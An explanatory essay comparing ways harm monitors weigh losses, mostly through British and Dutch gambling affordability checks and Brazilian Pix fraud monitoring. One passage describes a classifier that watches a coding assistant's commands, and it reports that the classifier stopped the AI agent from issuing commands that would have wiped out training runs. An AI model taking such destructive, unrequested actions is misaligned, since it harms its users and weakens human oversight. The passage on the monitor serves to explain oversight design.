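# Should AI harm monitors judge a loss by its size or by the victim's means?

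## What a harm monitor does and three ways to count a loss

A harm monitor is an automated system that watches events or behaviour and raises an alert when the estimated harm passes a set level. Banks run them on outgoing payments to catch fraud. Online gambling companies in Britain must run them on customers' accounts as a condition of their licence. More recently, AI developers have begun using one AI model to check the actions that another is about to take. The harm in these cases is often financial, and whoever builds the monitor must decide how to count it. A monitor can count a loss in pounds or give it a weight that depends on what the person had to begin with, and the two methods will flag different people.

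### The parts of a monitor

A monitor has five parts: the event it watches, the measure that turns the event into an amount of harm, the period over which harm adds up, the trigger (the level at which the monitor acts) and the response.

On Pix, Brazil's instant-payment network, nobody can reverse a transfer once it has settled, so a bank has to stop fraud beforehand. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates monitors for this job. A model scores each outgoing payment for signs of fraud, partly from the sender's previous 90 days of activity. One version of the monitor has two triggers on that score. Above the lower trigger, the bank holds the payment for a human analyst for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and the payment goes through if no analyst reaches it in time. Above the higher trigger, the bank refuses the payment. The measure of harm comes in at the end,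 when the researchers judge each version mainly by the share of victims' money lost.

A gambling company's monitor needs to cover a longer period, because little can be inferred from a single bet. The *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) from the Gambling Commission, Britain's gambling regulator, requires companies to track seven kinds of indicator, including how much a customer spends, how long they play, and account signs such as failed deposits. The responses escalate from a pop-up message, through phone calls and spending limits, to closing the account. When the signs are strong, the company must act automatically, then have a person review the case and let the customer contest the decision. A trigger doesn't have to limit spending. The Gambling Commission has stressed that customers can carry on gambling when their spending sets off the planned British check for financial difficulty.

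*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a monitor built into Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs commands on a computer. The event it monitors is a single command. A separate classifier blocks commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment, and the assistant then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving commands by hand. When Anthropic graded past sessions for harm, it used a scale from 0, for a reversible act such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible company-wide harm. Damage such as deleting rows from a live database scored 7. The scale doesn't account for the victim's means, although "company-wide" is relative to the company. A two-person firm whose entire source code leaked would presumably score as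 high as a multinational.

### Three people who each lose £400

Ann has a disposable income (income after tax) of £1,000 a month, Bill has £2,500 and Carol has £10,000. Each loses £400 in the same month.

An absolute measure counts the sum of money lost, whoever loses it, so all three losses are equal. A proportional measure divides the loss by the person's income, wealth or budget. Ann has lost 40% of her monthly disposable income, Bill 16% and Carol 4%. A utility-weighted measure estimates how much the person's welfare falls, assuming that losing a given sum harms a poorer person more. It also ranks Ann's loss above Bill's and Bill's above Carol's, but the gaps depend on how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises.

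The percentages depend on which measure of income is used. Suppose Ann spends £850 of her £1,000 on rent, food and bills. Her discretionary income, which is what remains after tax and essential costs, is £150. The same £400 loss is 267% of that. The Gambling Commission warns companies not to confuse the two kinds of income when they set their triggers. It also complains that many companies used to rely on deposit or loss triggers alone, and set them far too high for what most people have available to spend on leisure.

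In fraud detection, the absolute measure follows from a calculation in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020). Let *s* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *A* the amount, and *c* the fixed cost of investigating, which the bank pays whether or not the alarm is correct. Letting the payment go has an expected cost of *s* × *A* and flagging it costs *c*, so the bank should flag it whenever *s* is greater than *c*/*A*. For example, if a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and investigating costs €10, the expected loss is €100, so the bank should flag the transfer even though it is probably legitimate.

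The same formula protects small payments much less. If an investigation costs £10, a £400 payment is worth investigating at any suspicion above 2.5%, but a £50 payment only above 20%. Yet £50 is 5% of Ann's monthly income, a bigger share than Carol loses with £400. Höppner and colleagues note that their method works with any schedule of costs, so this result comes from their choice to minimise the company's loss. They describe the company's ultimate goal as profit, and a bank that has to refund £400 loses £400 whoever the customer is.

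### Who gets attention first

A lower trigger produces more alerts, and real monitors have limited staff to review them. In the Pix simulation, a team of six analysts let only 2% of the alerts from the two-trigger monitor expire unread. With a team of three, 77% expired, and the share of victims' money that the monitor caught before settlement fell from 57% to 24%. A version that raised its trigger as the queue grew let only 12% expire and caught 40% of the money. These figures come from an artificial population with a partly assumed mix of frauds, so they don't show what a real bank would save. The mechanism is general enough to apply elsewhere, since alerts beyond a team's capacity go unread and don't protect anyone.

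Reviewers have limited attention as well as limited time. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, against 89% for the classifier. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the decline among the testers is more relevant here. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the same pattern holds for fraud analysts, needless alerts make them less attentive to the next real case.

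*Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) gives a formal model of an inspector who can check only a fraction *k* of incoming transactions. It measures a method's success by the expected share of true frauds that are among those checked. When checks are limited in this way, the measure of harm determines which cases are checked first. If an analyst has time for one case, the absolute measure gives no reason to choose Ann, Bill or Carol over the others, while the proportional measure puts Ann first. If Carol's loss rises to £1,000, the absolute measure puts her first, but the proportional measure still puts Ann first because Carol has lost only 10%. If held payments go through at a deadline, the payment ranked second may go through unchecked.

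Engineers face the same choice when they score the monitor afterwards. If they count frauds caught, Ann's case and Carol's earn equal credit. If they count money saved, as Zeimarani and colleagues do, Carol's £1,000 earns two and a half times the credit of Ann's £400. An engineer who tunes a monitor to that score will shift analysts' time towards people with more to lose, probably without meaning to.

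### Losses people choose to risk

Ann might have lost her £400 on an online slot machine, to a fraudster, or because an AI agent with access to her account paid the wrong bill. The case for stepping in differs across these three causes, even though the sum is the same.

Gamblers choose to risk their money, and many think the fun is worth the money. So even when the monitor is right, protection gets in the way of something the person wanted to do. Rhodes (2026), writing for the British regulator in *Financial risk assessments update*, responds to the common complaint that nobody runs a financial check on a person who buys a car or clothes. She replies that Parliament has long regulated gambling partly because of the harm it can cause, and that a pilot found high-spending customers in financial difficulty more often than the comparison population. That is a fair reason for gambling companies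 to run checks at all, but it does less to justify a proportional trigger, under which Ann faces questions over a £400 stake that Carol can place without being asked. In a letter that Focus Gaming News covered in *Gambling Commission CEO blasts “imbalanced stories” on affordability checks*, the regulator's chief executive described the aim as a balance between "individual freedom to gamble" and protection for the most vulnerable.

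Fraud and an AI agent's mistakes are different because someone or something else imposes the loss. At Anthropic, the classifier once stopped Claude from issuing commands that would have wiped out training runs on hundreds of processors. No engineer had chosen to risk those runs. Similarly, when a bank stops a thief, the customer gives up nothing they wanted. Ann has no grounds to object if the bank examines her case first, though Carol, at the back of the queue, might. The bank interferes with a customer's freedom only when it makes a mistake, such as blocking an honest payment. Zeimarani and colleagues charge their simulated monitors an assumed 50 reais plus 2% of the payment for each such mistake.

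It is not always clear whether someone freely chose a loss. Victims of many scams transfer the money themselves because they believed a lie. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, many of them by reflex according to Anthropic, so a user who approves a destructive command has given little more than formal consent. According to the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, people in the most serious category of problem gambling "may have lost control of their behaviour", so the objection from free choice is weaker for them.

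### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor can raise a false alarm about an unharmed person or miss a harmed one. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmed people whom the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of unharmed people whom it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who have been harmed.

To work out any of these, researchers need a separate sign of who has been harmed. For gambling they commonly use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a survey scale of nine questions such as "Have you bet more than you could really afford to lose?" Each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always), so totals range from 0 to 27. A total of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. In the British survey for 2025, 2.4% of all adults scored 8 or more, as did 4.0% of those who had gambled in the past year.

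Langeland, Johnsen and colleagues (2022), in *One size does not fit all*, took the answers of 14,630 Norwegian gamblers and looked for the yearly spending that best separates people who score 3 or more, 4.9% of the sample, from the rest. Two standard methods gave them very different triggers from the same data. A method that balances sensitivity against specificity put the trigger at 4,243 kroner, and a method that balances sensitivity against precision put it at 23,034. For every 1,000 gamblers, 49 of whom score 3 or more, their figures work out roughly like this:

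| Trigger (yearly spending) | Harmed and flagged | Harmed and missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,243 kroner | 31 | 18 | 212 | 63% | 78% | 13% |
| 23,034 kroner | 12 | 37 | 10 | 24% | 99% | 54% |

Langeland and colleagues prefer the higher trigger and see the lower one as useful only for comparison. That seems too strong. Seven false alarms for every correct one are too many for a company that freezes accounts, but a company that responds with a pop-up message can tolerate them and may well prefer them to missing 37 of 49 people.

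The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes how well a measure performs across all possible triggers. It is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen harmed person above a randomly chosen unharmed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Yearly spending reached 0.75 in the Norwegian data. The AUC doesn't account for how rare harm is, so it can make a monitor look far more useful than it is. In the Pix simulation, about 56 payments in a million are fraudulent. A monitor that caught all 56 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the honest payments would have an AUC of at least 0.99, but it would also produce about 10,000 false alarms for analysts to check.

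### What a measure has to do

A designer has to decide which of the three measures a harm monitor should use, and whether to use the same one for a gambler, a fraud victim and the user of an AI agent. A good measure ranks people who have come to harm above people who have not, with enough precision for reviewers to cope. Researchers can test part of this directly by using gambling surveys to compare money lost with the share of income lost. However, the PGSI includes a question about betting more than one can afford, so the test for harm already takes a person's means into account. Langeland and colleagues concede that critics fault the index for leaning towards financial harm.

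A harm measure has to do more than rank losses. A bank sees the amount of a payment immediately, but it may have to infer a customer's savings, debts and essential costs or get them from elsewhere, with some loss of privacy and some error. If developers give an AI system the goal of keeping measured harm low, the measure also has to be hard for the system to lower without reducing the actual harm.

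## Setting the trigger at a fixed sum: the British gambling checks

The simplest trigger is the same sum of money for everybody. A gambling company can apply it using only its own payment records, without knowing a customer's income or debts. Britain has been arguing since 2020 about what the sum should be, and has settled on two kinds of check. The financial vulnerability check is already in force. Once a customer's net deposits (money paid in minus money withdrawn) reach £150 in 30 days, the company searches public records for signs such as bankruptcy. The financial risk assessment, which has not started, will apply to customers who deposit thousands of pounds. A credit reference agency will tell the company whether they are in financial difficulty.

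### The first proposals

In 2020 James Noyes and Jake Shepherd, writing for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, proposed a "soft cap" of £100 a month on net deposits. Customers who wanted to gamble more would have to prove they could afford to lose the money. The foundation argued that most gamblers already kept to that sum, that it left room for a socially acceptable amount of leisure spending, and that it would stop gambling from pushing poorer households below a poverty line. Only the last of these reasons concerns harm, since the first two describe what people usually do.

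Later that year the Gambling Commission asked for evidence on compulsory checks. According to *The Affordability Consultation*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, the regulator thought a £100 monthly loss was likely to be the lowest possible trigger and considered anything above £2,000 unrealistic. It had already ruled out checking every new customer, according to CMS's *Gambling Commission launches consultation on remote customer interaction*. In 2020, then, people who agreed that nobody should gamble more than they can afford could still propose triggers that differed by a factor of twenty.

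### How income figures supported the sums

The government proposed its own thresholds in April 2023 in the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *High Stakes* (2023), a White Paper (a formal statement of planned policy). Customers who lost £125 in a month or £500 in a year would face a vulnerability check. A loss of £1,000 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days would trigger a closer check, with those sums halved for customers aged 18 to 24. The department expected about 20% of accounts to trigger the vulnerability check in a year and about 3% to trigger the closer check.

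The department drew on evidence about what customers already spent, how common harm was, and how much discretionary income people had. The income figures came from a YouGov survey, which sorted people into bands. Adding up the bands gives the share of people for whom a monthly loss would exceed their discretionary income:

| Monthly loss | Share of all adults with less than this | Share of 18- to 24-year-olds with less than this |
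|---|---|---|
| £125 | 34% | 41% |
| £250 | 54% | 62% |
| £500 | 73% | 77% |
| £1,000 | 89% | 92% |
| £2,000 | 98% | 99% |

With the table, a company that knows only how much a customer lost in a month can estimate the chance that the loss exceeds the customer's discretionary income. The chance is one in three for a loss of £125 and about nine in ten for £1,000. The proposed trigger was a loss of £1,000 in a single day. The department reasoned that the more someone spends, the fewer people could afford to spend as much without harm.

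The sums therefore did take account of means, but only those of the whole population. The inference is unsound because the people who lost £1,000 aren't a random sample of adults. Wealthy people are more likely to have £1,000 to lose. The true share of such customers who can't afford the loss can't be calculated from income tables, but it is probably well below 89%.

The evidence on harm had a similar limit. The department cited research in which 22% of regular online gamblers with annual losses over £700 met the PGSI standard for problem gambling two years later, a high rate but still a minority. It also described a customer who lost £36,000 in four days, more than the median household's disposable income for a year. Another lost about £33,000 in three months, although the company held information suggesting an income of £8,500 a year. Any trigger under discussion would have caught both,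 so these cases support having a trigger but don't help in choosing between £125 and £2,000. Wiggin had made much the same complaint in 2020, that the regulator was using cases of enormous losses to justify checks on average customers.

In its 2024 response to the *Summer 2023 consultation*, the Gambling Commission updated the income figures and reported that the share of adults with less than £125 a month to spend had fallen from 34% to 29%. This fall looks like an artefact. The 2024 table includes the 16% of people who didn't know or wouldn't answer, while the bands in the 2020 table add up to 100% without any such group. Among people who gave an answer in 2024, the share was still about 34%.

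The same correction weakens part of the case for lower triggers for young adults. The department had argued that 18- to 24-year-olds have the least discretionary income, and in 2020 they did. In 2024, about 35% of the 18- to 24-year-olds who answered had less than £125 a month, almost the same share as among adults in general. The department's other reasons, including weaker impulse control and inexperience with money, don't depend on income.

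### The vulnerability check takes effect

At the end of August 2024, the Gambling Commission introduced vulnerability checks triggered by £500 of net deposits in 30 days. It lowered the trigger to £150 in February 2025. According to the Racing Post's *Gambling review*, the Commission had raised the monthly sum from the proposed £125, dropped the annual trigger and taken withdrawals into account. The White Paper had used net losses instead of net deposits. A customer who pays in £200 and hasn't yet placed a bet has a net deposit of £200 but no loss. Neither measure includes winnings that the customer leaves in the account and then gambles away.

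An annual trigger is meant to catch slow losses. Someone who loses £120 every month never reaches £125 in a month but passes £500 in the fifth. The Gambling Commission modelled bank transactions from 4,000 people, about half of them gamblers, and found few such cases. Only 1.6% passed £500 in a year without passing £150 in a month. The same data supported keeping both a daily and a 90-day trigger for the closer check. About as many people passed £1,000 in a day as passed £2,000 in 90 days, but between a fifth and a quarter of each group did not pass the other trigger.

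The Gambling Commission also dropped its proposal that companies consider two indirect signs of a customer's means, the affluence of their postcode and the average pay for their job. It did so because many people who answered the consultation objected that neighbours can have very different finances, and so can people with the same job title. The check now covers only public records such as bankruptcy orders and unpaid debts. This is an improvement because these records are about the individual, but the change also removed the only part of the check related to how much a person earns.

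The new rule was a smaller change than the debate about it made it seem. About 68% of companies already ran some kind of vulnerability check, according to Focus Gaming News' *Financial checks caused no unintended consequences for most operators, Gambling Commission says*. The £150 trigger still reaches roughly one in four online gamblers, according to research that The Canary (2025) covered.

### The July 2026 decision

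In July 2026 the Gambling Commission announced that it would go ahead with financial risk assessments in stages. The White Paper's sums were net losses, and the new ones are net deposits:

| Customer and period | White Paper, 2023 | Stage 1 | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and over, 24 hours | £1,000 | £5,000 | £1,000 |
| 25 and over, 90 days | £2,000 | none | £3,000 |
| Under 25, 24 hours | £500 | £2,500 | £750 |
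| Under 25, 90 days | £1,000 | none | £2,000 |

Only the largest companies will take part in Stage 1. Rhodes, who announced the decision for the regulator, said fewer than 0.5% of customers deposit more than £5,000 in a day. The final triggers would cover less than 3% of accounts. The regulator has not yet set sums for the stages in between.

Three of the four final sums are higher than the department proposed. The 90-day trigger for customers over 25 is now equivalent to about £1,000 a month, and by the department's figures 89% of adults had less than that to spend. Rhodes gave no income figures to support the new sums, and defended the slow start on practical grounds, mainly that companies need time to prepare and to learn how to respond proportionately.

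Stage 1 also leaves out losses that build up over time. It would catch the customer who lost £36,000 in four days, but could easily miss the one who lost £33,000 in three months, at an average of under £370 a day.

The regulator has kept to its plan since then. In an October speech in Peru, its acting chief executive answered critics of the checks (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Holds Its Line on Financial Risk Assessments*). In November the Commission set up a Delivery group and a Credit Information group to prepare for the launch (*UKGC Sets Up Two Groups For Financial Risk Checks*, 2026). Stage 1 still had no start date, but the regulator was due to confirm the timetable at the end of the year (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*).

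### Is it an affordability check?

When a customer passes the trigger, the company asks a credit reference agency for an assessment. The agency looks for defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears and debt management plans, which are arrangements for paying off debts in affordable instalments. It gives the company an overall rating and information on those four points. The company then considers these alongside everything else it knows about the customer and decides what to do.

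Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments pilot*, insists that the current plan is not an "affordability check", because nobody assesses the customer's income or how much they could afford to gamble. That is accurate, but under the White Paper's version the closer check was to consider discretionary income, and the department suggested that agencies might supply an estimate of disposable income. Some of the industry's suspicion also has a basis in the regulator's past conduct. In a 2020 enforcement report, which Wiggin quotes, the Commission said companies should ask for payslips, tax returns or bank statements from customers who wanted to spend more than the national average.

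The rule uses a fixed sum to decide whom to check, then uses the customer's means to decide whom to help. A company gets a warning only if the customer's net deposits pass the fixed sum and the agency finds debt trouble. Neither step measures the deposits as a share of the customer's means.

Suppose Ann has a disposable income of £1,000 a month and Carol has £10,000. Under the final rules, Ann could deposit her entire income for 90 days, about £2,960, without triggering a risk assessment. Carol would pass the £3,000 trigger with about 10% of her income over the same period. If she has never missed a payment, her assessment comes back clear and she can carry on gambling. Even if Ann has missed several payments, no agency would check her record, because she hasn't reached the trigger. She would have had a vulnerability check in her first month, but it covers only public records, where missed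 payments usually don't appear until a creditor has gone to court.

Even above the trigger, the assessment measures means only narrowly. Arrears show that someone is failing to meet existing commitments, but not how large a loss they could absorb. The customer with an income of £8,500 could lose £33,000 of savings, or of a relative's money, and still pass the assessment with a clean credit file. The assessment now leaves out income, which is central to one of the White Paper's most striking cases.

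Still, starting with a fixed sum makes sense because the company needs only its own deposit records to apply it, and requests credit data on only a small minority of customers. A proportional trigger would require the company to know every customer's income in advance. The fixed sum depends on the customer's age, which companies have to verify anyway.

### Who supports the sums and who objects

The 2023 consultation drew 1,965 written responses, 1,592 of them from members of the public. Many said their own gambling would reach one of the triggers, and many objected to the whole idea. In its response to the *Summer 2023 consultation*, the Gambling Commission records complaints that a daily cup of coffee costs more than the vulnerability trigger. The Commission also paid Yonder, a research company, to survey 1,000 online gamblers, of whom 74% supported the package and 7% opposed it.

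The two results are compatible, since people who expect to face a check have the most reason to write in. The survey is the better guide to what gamblers in general think. But its support for the checks was lower among people with higher PGSI scores, whom the checks are supposed to help.

In the survey, 56% of gamblers thought the £125 monthly trigger was right and 30% thought it was too low. For the £1,000 daily trigger, 51% thought it was right, 35% too high and 6% too low. Those who disagreed with the triggers tended to want small spenders checked later and big spenders checked sooner. The regulator has since raised the monthly trigger slightly, but for Stage 1 it has also raised the daily trigger, which more gamblers wanted lowered than raised.

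### Averages and the people below the trigger

Wiggin objected in 2020 that population figures are a very imprecise way to find people who spend more than they can afford, because incomes vary so much between places and groups. The regulator replies that reaching the trigger only starts a check. This answers the objection for customers who reach the trigger, because the check replaces the average with facts about the individual. Customers below the trigger get no check, so they are still judged by the average alone.

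Charities worry most about those customers. They told the Gambling Commission that the triggers for risk assessments were too high and would come too late for some people. Some added that even £125 in a month was a high loss for many of the people they support. The White Paper quotes someone who never bet more than £50 at a time but still went bankrupt, with debts in the tens of thousands. That person said a trigger of £500 or more would have missed them. The present £150 trigger might well have caught them, because it is based on total deposits over a month rather than the size of each bet.

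Multiple accounts make the problem worse, because each company counts only the deposits a customer makes with it. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport reported that online gamblers hold three accounts on average, although they use only one or two in a typical month. Someone could deposit £140 a month with each of three companies, £420 in all, without triggering a check. The department supported a system for companies to share data, but the system's first trial covered only customers who had disclosed serious harm and then had an account closed by a company.

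Rhodes replies that companies must already watch every customer for other signs of harm, and that credit data are too sensitive to share at lower levels of spending. The privacy argument is sound for credit data, but it doesn't show that £150 is the right trigger for a search of public records. Her other point relies on companies watching customers well. The regulator says they have often done this badly, which was one reason for introducing the checks.

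### Wealthy customers, racing and illegal sites

Wealthy customers complain about interference and loss of privacy. A fixed sum also treats betting on horses and playing online slots alike, but racing supporters argue that betting on horses is less risky and should be exempt.

The regulator answers that Carol shouldn't notice her assessment. In the pilot, 97% of assessments required nothing from the customer. Rhodes expects the assessments to reduce the demands for documents that companies now make based on spending alone. If she is right, a wealthy customer with no debt trouble will have less hassle than today. The objection to a company seeing credit data at all still applies, whether or not the customer notices.

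The industry has more at stake than the regulator's figure of "under 3% of accounts" suggests. The White Paper estimated that about a quarter of revenue comes from 1% of accounts and about 60% from the top 5%. Rhodes accepts that revenue will fall, but says the losses will come primarily from high spenders in financial difficulty. Wiggin's *Financial risk assessments to be introduced in stages* questions the evidence for this. It reports that companies also fear losing revenue from customers who are not in difficulty, who may spend less or leave to avoid providing documents. Nobody can know which customers the losses will come from until the assessments start.

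Customers who leave may go to illegal sites, which do no checks. The White Paper cites industry estimates that 70% to 90% of customers would refuse to hand over documents such as payslips, but those estimates are weak evidence about a background check for which customers hand over nothing. Racing depends on betting income, and the British Horseracing Authority put its possible loss at up to £250 million a year if bettors moved, according to *UKGC postpones launch of financial risk assessment program*. That figure is a worst case from an interested party. In April 2026 Rhodes pointed out that no customer had yet faced any action because of an assessment, so the assessments couldn't be driving people away, whatever the effect of companies' own document requests.

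Rhodes's reply is weaker for the customers whom an assessment flags. Someone in debt who faces a deposit limit has a strong motive to try an unlicensed site, where they would have the least protection. Rhodes accepts that the risk depends on how companies respond. She wants them to start with milder steps, such as sending less marketing, and not to close every flagged account.

Companies say they still don't know what the regulator expects them to do after a flag. Wiggin asks what the phrase "or more where needed" in the official list of responses means in practice. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, says credit checks gave inconsistent results in the pilot, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers*. The regulator has promised guidance, and says it won't punish companies for failing to act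 on an assessment in the early stages as long as they meet their existing duties. That is fair to the companies, but it lets them decide how to respond to customers they earn money from.

Criticism has also come from a supporter of stricter rules. Noyes, who had co-written the £100 proposal, resigned from an advisory group over the timetable for the assessments. He wanted evaluation findings before the decision, and in a letter quoted in BettingJobs' *A shambles*, he called it "astonishing" that the assessments would begin before any meaningful independent evaluation. The regulator has replied that NatCen, a social research institute, has been evaluating the pilot and that evaluation will continue after the launch.

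### Fixed sums in bank-transfer fraud

British rules for victims of bank-transfer fraud also combine fixed sums with consideration of the victim's circumstances. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. A bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, unless the victim's vulnerability made it harder for them to guard against the scam.

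A £100 excess is 10% of Ann's monthly disposable income and 1% of Carol's. The waiver doesn't directly correct for that, because it depends on whether the victim could have protected themselves, and a low income alone doesn't qualify. The fraud rules do avoid one weakness of the gambling checks, because they set no minimum loss before the bank considers the victim's circumstances. The victim's claim starts the process, so a vulnerable person who loses £90 can get all of it back.

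## Setting the trigger as a share of income

Under the planned British rules, Ann can deposit her whole income for three months without setting off a financial risk assessment. A trigger set as a share of income would catch her in the first month. The Netherlands has used such a trigger since October 2024, alongside fixed sums for customers whose income the gambling company doesn't know. A company there has to check whether a customer can afford their gambling once their net deposits pass €700 in a calendar month, or €300 if they are aged 18 to 23. If the company knows the customer's income, deposits of 30% or more of that income count as a sign that they can't.

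### The Dutch conditions in order

The trigger comes from the Kansspelautoriteit's *Beleidsregel verantwoord spelen 2024* (2024), a policy rule on responsible gambling from the Dutch regulator. It has four conditions, and a company uses the first one for which it has the information:

1. If the company knows how much of the customer's net monthly income is free for recreation, the trigger is any net deposit above that amount.
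2. If it knows only the net income, the trigger is 30% of that income.
3. If it doesn't know the income and the customer is 18 to 23, the trigger is anything above €300.
4. For all other customers, it is anything above €700.

The response is stronger than in Britain. The regulator expects the company to block further deposits at once, either for the rest of the month or until it is plausible that the customer can afford them. Suppose a customer of unknown income deposits €300 three times, bringing net deposits to €900. The company blocks the next deposit. If the customer then withdraws €400, net deposits fall to €500 and the customer can deposit again. Withdrawing money to get round the block and then depositing even more is another warning sign.

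The Kansspelautoriteit's *Netto stortingslimiet*, an information sheet for players, describes the €700 as advice and not law. A company may depart from it for a good enough reason, for example if a professional poker player needs a larger sum for a tournament. The Government of the Netherlands' *Measures introduced to ensure better protection for online gamblers* describes a separate rule that took effect on the same day. New customers who want a deposit limit above €350 a month (€150 for young adults) must first have personal contact with the company.

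Because of the order of the conditions, the share of income protects poorer customers less than it seems to. Someone with a net income of €1,500 can deposit €700, or 47% of their income, as long as the company doesn't know what they earn. If they hand over a payslip, their trigger drops to €450. The two triggers are equal at a net income of about €2,333, so anyone who earns less has a good reason not to disclose it. The regulator doesn't expect companies to ask unprompted.

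### Where the 30% comes from

The regulator took the 30% from national statistics, which show that people put about that share of their income toward recreation and saving. It then used figures from 2020 to 2022 to estimate the recreational part of the median income, and rounded the results to €700 and €300.

The average includes saving, so a customer who reaches the trigger has gambled as much as a typical person puts towards holidays, hobbies, meals out and emergency savings combined. Like two of the arguments for the £100 cap in Britain, the figure measures what people usually do, not how much harm they suffer. The regulator accepts that people with below-median incomes probably have less than 30% to spare, but it kept the same percentage for everyone.

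### Proving an income

A company that wants more deposits has an interest in overestimating a customer's income, because the same loss is then a smaller share of it. The regulator has therefore spent much of its effort since 2024 on what companies may count as income.

The Kansspelautoriteit's first guidance, *Draagkrachttoetsen Zorgplicht* (February 2025), accepts payslips and tax returns but rejects customers' own statements, questionnaires and general tests of plausibility. The updated *Draagkrachttoetsen Zorgplicht* (2026) lists how companies had continued to inflate customers' incomes. Some used the highest of several payslips. Others, with access to bank data, averaged income over three, six, nine or twelve months, whichever gave the highest figure. Some treated a yearly holiday payment as if it arrived every month.

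The regulator also excludes borrowed money, gifts, a partner's income, and benefits paid for a purpose such as rent or children. It doesn't let companies estimate a customer's free income from published averages, because those averages don't reflect the particular customer's costs. It supports companies that use a percentage below 30% for people on low incomes, or that lower a customer's limit when the documents show that a lower one is needed.

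The best-documented dispute is with Hillside, the company behind bet365. The Kansspelautoriteit's *Besluit op bezwaar* (August 2026) upheld an order against the company after the regulator examined 12 customer accounts. Hillside had asked some customers what they earned and compared the answers with national statistics or a LinkedIn profile. By Hillside's own calculations, the deposit limits the regulator found ranged from 32% to 103% of the customer's net monthly income.

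Hillside argued that the policy rule doesn't mention documents, and that a company often has enough reliable information without them. The regulator replied that a customer's statement is reliable only if the customer is honest, and that people who gamble too much have the most reason to avoid a limit. It also objected that Hillside had set some limits using guidance on money laundering, which is about whether money is legal, not whether the customer can afford to lose it. The regulator's argument is stronger, because checking a customer's statement against national statistics on what similar people earn catches only implausible lies.

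### What happened after October 2024

The Kansspelautoriteit's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* compares the months before and after the rules took effect. It uses records that 29 companies must keep, covering July 2024 to May 2025, along with the companies' revenue figures and a consumer panel.

| | Before October 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts above the €700 or €300 trigger | 9.7% | 3.8% in October 2024, 2.2% in March 2025 |
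| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
| Accounts losing over €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of revenue from those accounts | 74% | 21% |

The fall from 9.7% to 2.2% mostly shows that companies obeyed. If a company blocks deposits at the trigger, few accounts can go far past it. The regulator suggests that the further drop by March came from its February intervention, when it called companies to account over their affordability tests.

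The fall in large losses is more impressive and was immediate. But more accounts now lose around €300 or €700 a month, so some customers seem to be gambling up to the trigger. Losing that much could be a great improvement for someone who used to lose €2,000 but still ruinous for someone who earns €1,200, and the data can't distinguish these cases because they don't include incomes.

The study shows that recorded losses fell, but not whether fewer people came to harm, because nobody asked these customers about debts or missed bills, or asked them the PGSI questions. It also has no comparison group, so other changes may explain some of the fall. The new rule on deposit limits began on the same day, and the tax on gambling rose from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025.

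Some of the losses may have moved elsewhere. The regulator can't link one person's accounts at different companies, so a customer who replaced one monthly loss of €1,500 with three of €500 would look like a success. This probably didn't happen on a large scale, because the average number of accounts per player stayed at about 2.5. Illegal sites are a bigger worry. Google searches for the 100 most popular ones rose by 23%, although 93% of players still visited only legal sites in early 2025. Because a few heavy gamblers account for so much of the money, illegal sites' share of revenue could be much larger than their share of players. Sira Consulting's *Ontwerp draagkrachttoets online kansspelen* (2025), a study of how to design a better affordability test, cites an estimate that the illegal market was as large as the legal one by revenue, even though only about 9% of players used it.

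### The case for a share

None of this counts against using a share of income in principle. The Dutch trigger is a fixed €700 for anyone who hasn't proved an income, so the study tests that sum at least as much as it tests the 30% share.

The main argument for a share is that it adjusts to each person's means, so a 30% trigger would prompt a check on Ann at £300 a month and on Carol at £3,000. A share also keeps up with pay, whereas a regulator has to revise a fixed sum every few years or let inflation lower its real value.

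Heffron (2026), in *Gambling financial risk assessments are good*, argues that banks should look at the proportion of income that a customer gambles and offer support early. Writing for Money and Mental Health, a British charity, he welcomes the planned British checks but considers their triggers too high, since many people who gamble less than £1,000 a month are likely to be experiencing harm. Using banks would avoid two of the Dutch difficulties, because a bank can see wages arriving without asking for a payslip, and payments to every gambling company at once, at least from the accounts it holds.

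Heffron also cites Canada's Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines, which advise people to gamble no more than 1% of their household income. He calculates that this is £29 a month on an average gross salary of £2,886 a month, or £87 over 90 days. The British trigger for the same period will be £3,000. His figure is a little low because it applies a household share to one person's pay. A couple with two such salaries could gamble £58 a month under the guidelines.

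The 1% guideline is so much lower than the 30% Dutch trigger because it is meant to help people keep their risk low, while the trigger stops them from depositing. For Ann, 1% is £10 a month, roughly one lottery ticket a week. A bank could reasonably send a friendly message to customers somewhat above that level, but blocking their payments would be absurd.

### When 10% is worse than 30%

Dan's income is £1,000 a month after tax, and £900 of it goes on rent, food, bills and loan repayments. He loses £100, which is 10% of his income, and has nothing left. Carol loses £3,000 of her £10,000, which is 30%, and still has £7,000.

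A 30% trigger flags Carol and misses Dan. If the designer lowers it to 10%, it catches Dan, but Carol gets an alert at a loss of £1,000, when she still has £9,000. No single share of income works for both, because poorer people usually need a larger share of their income for essentials.

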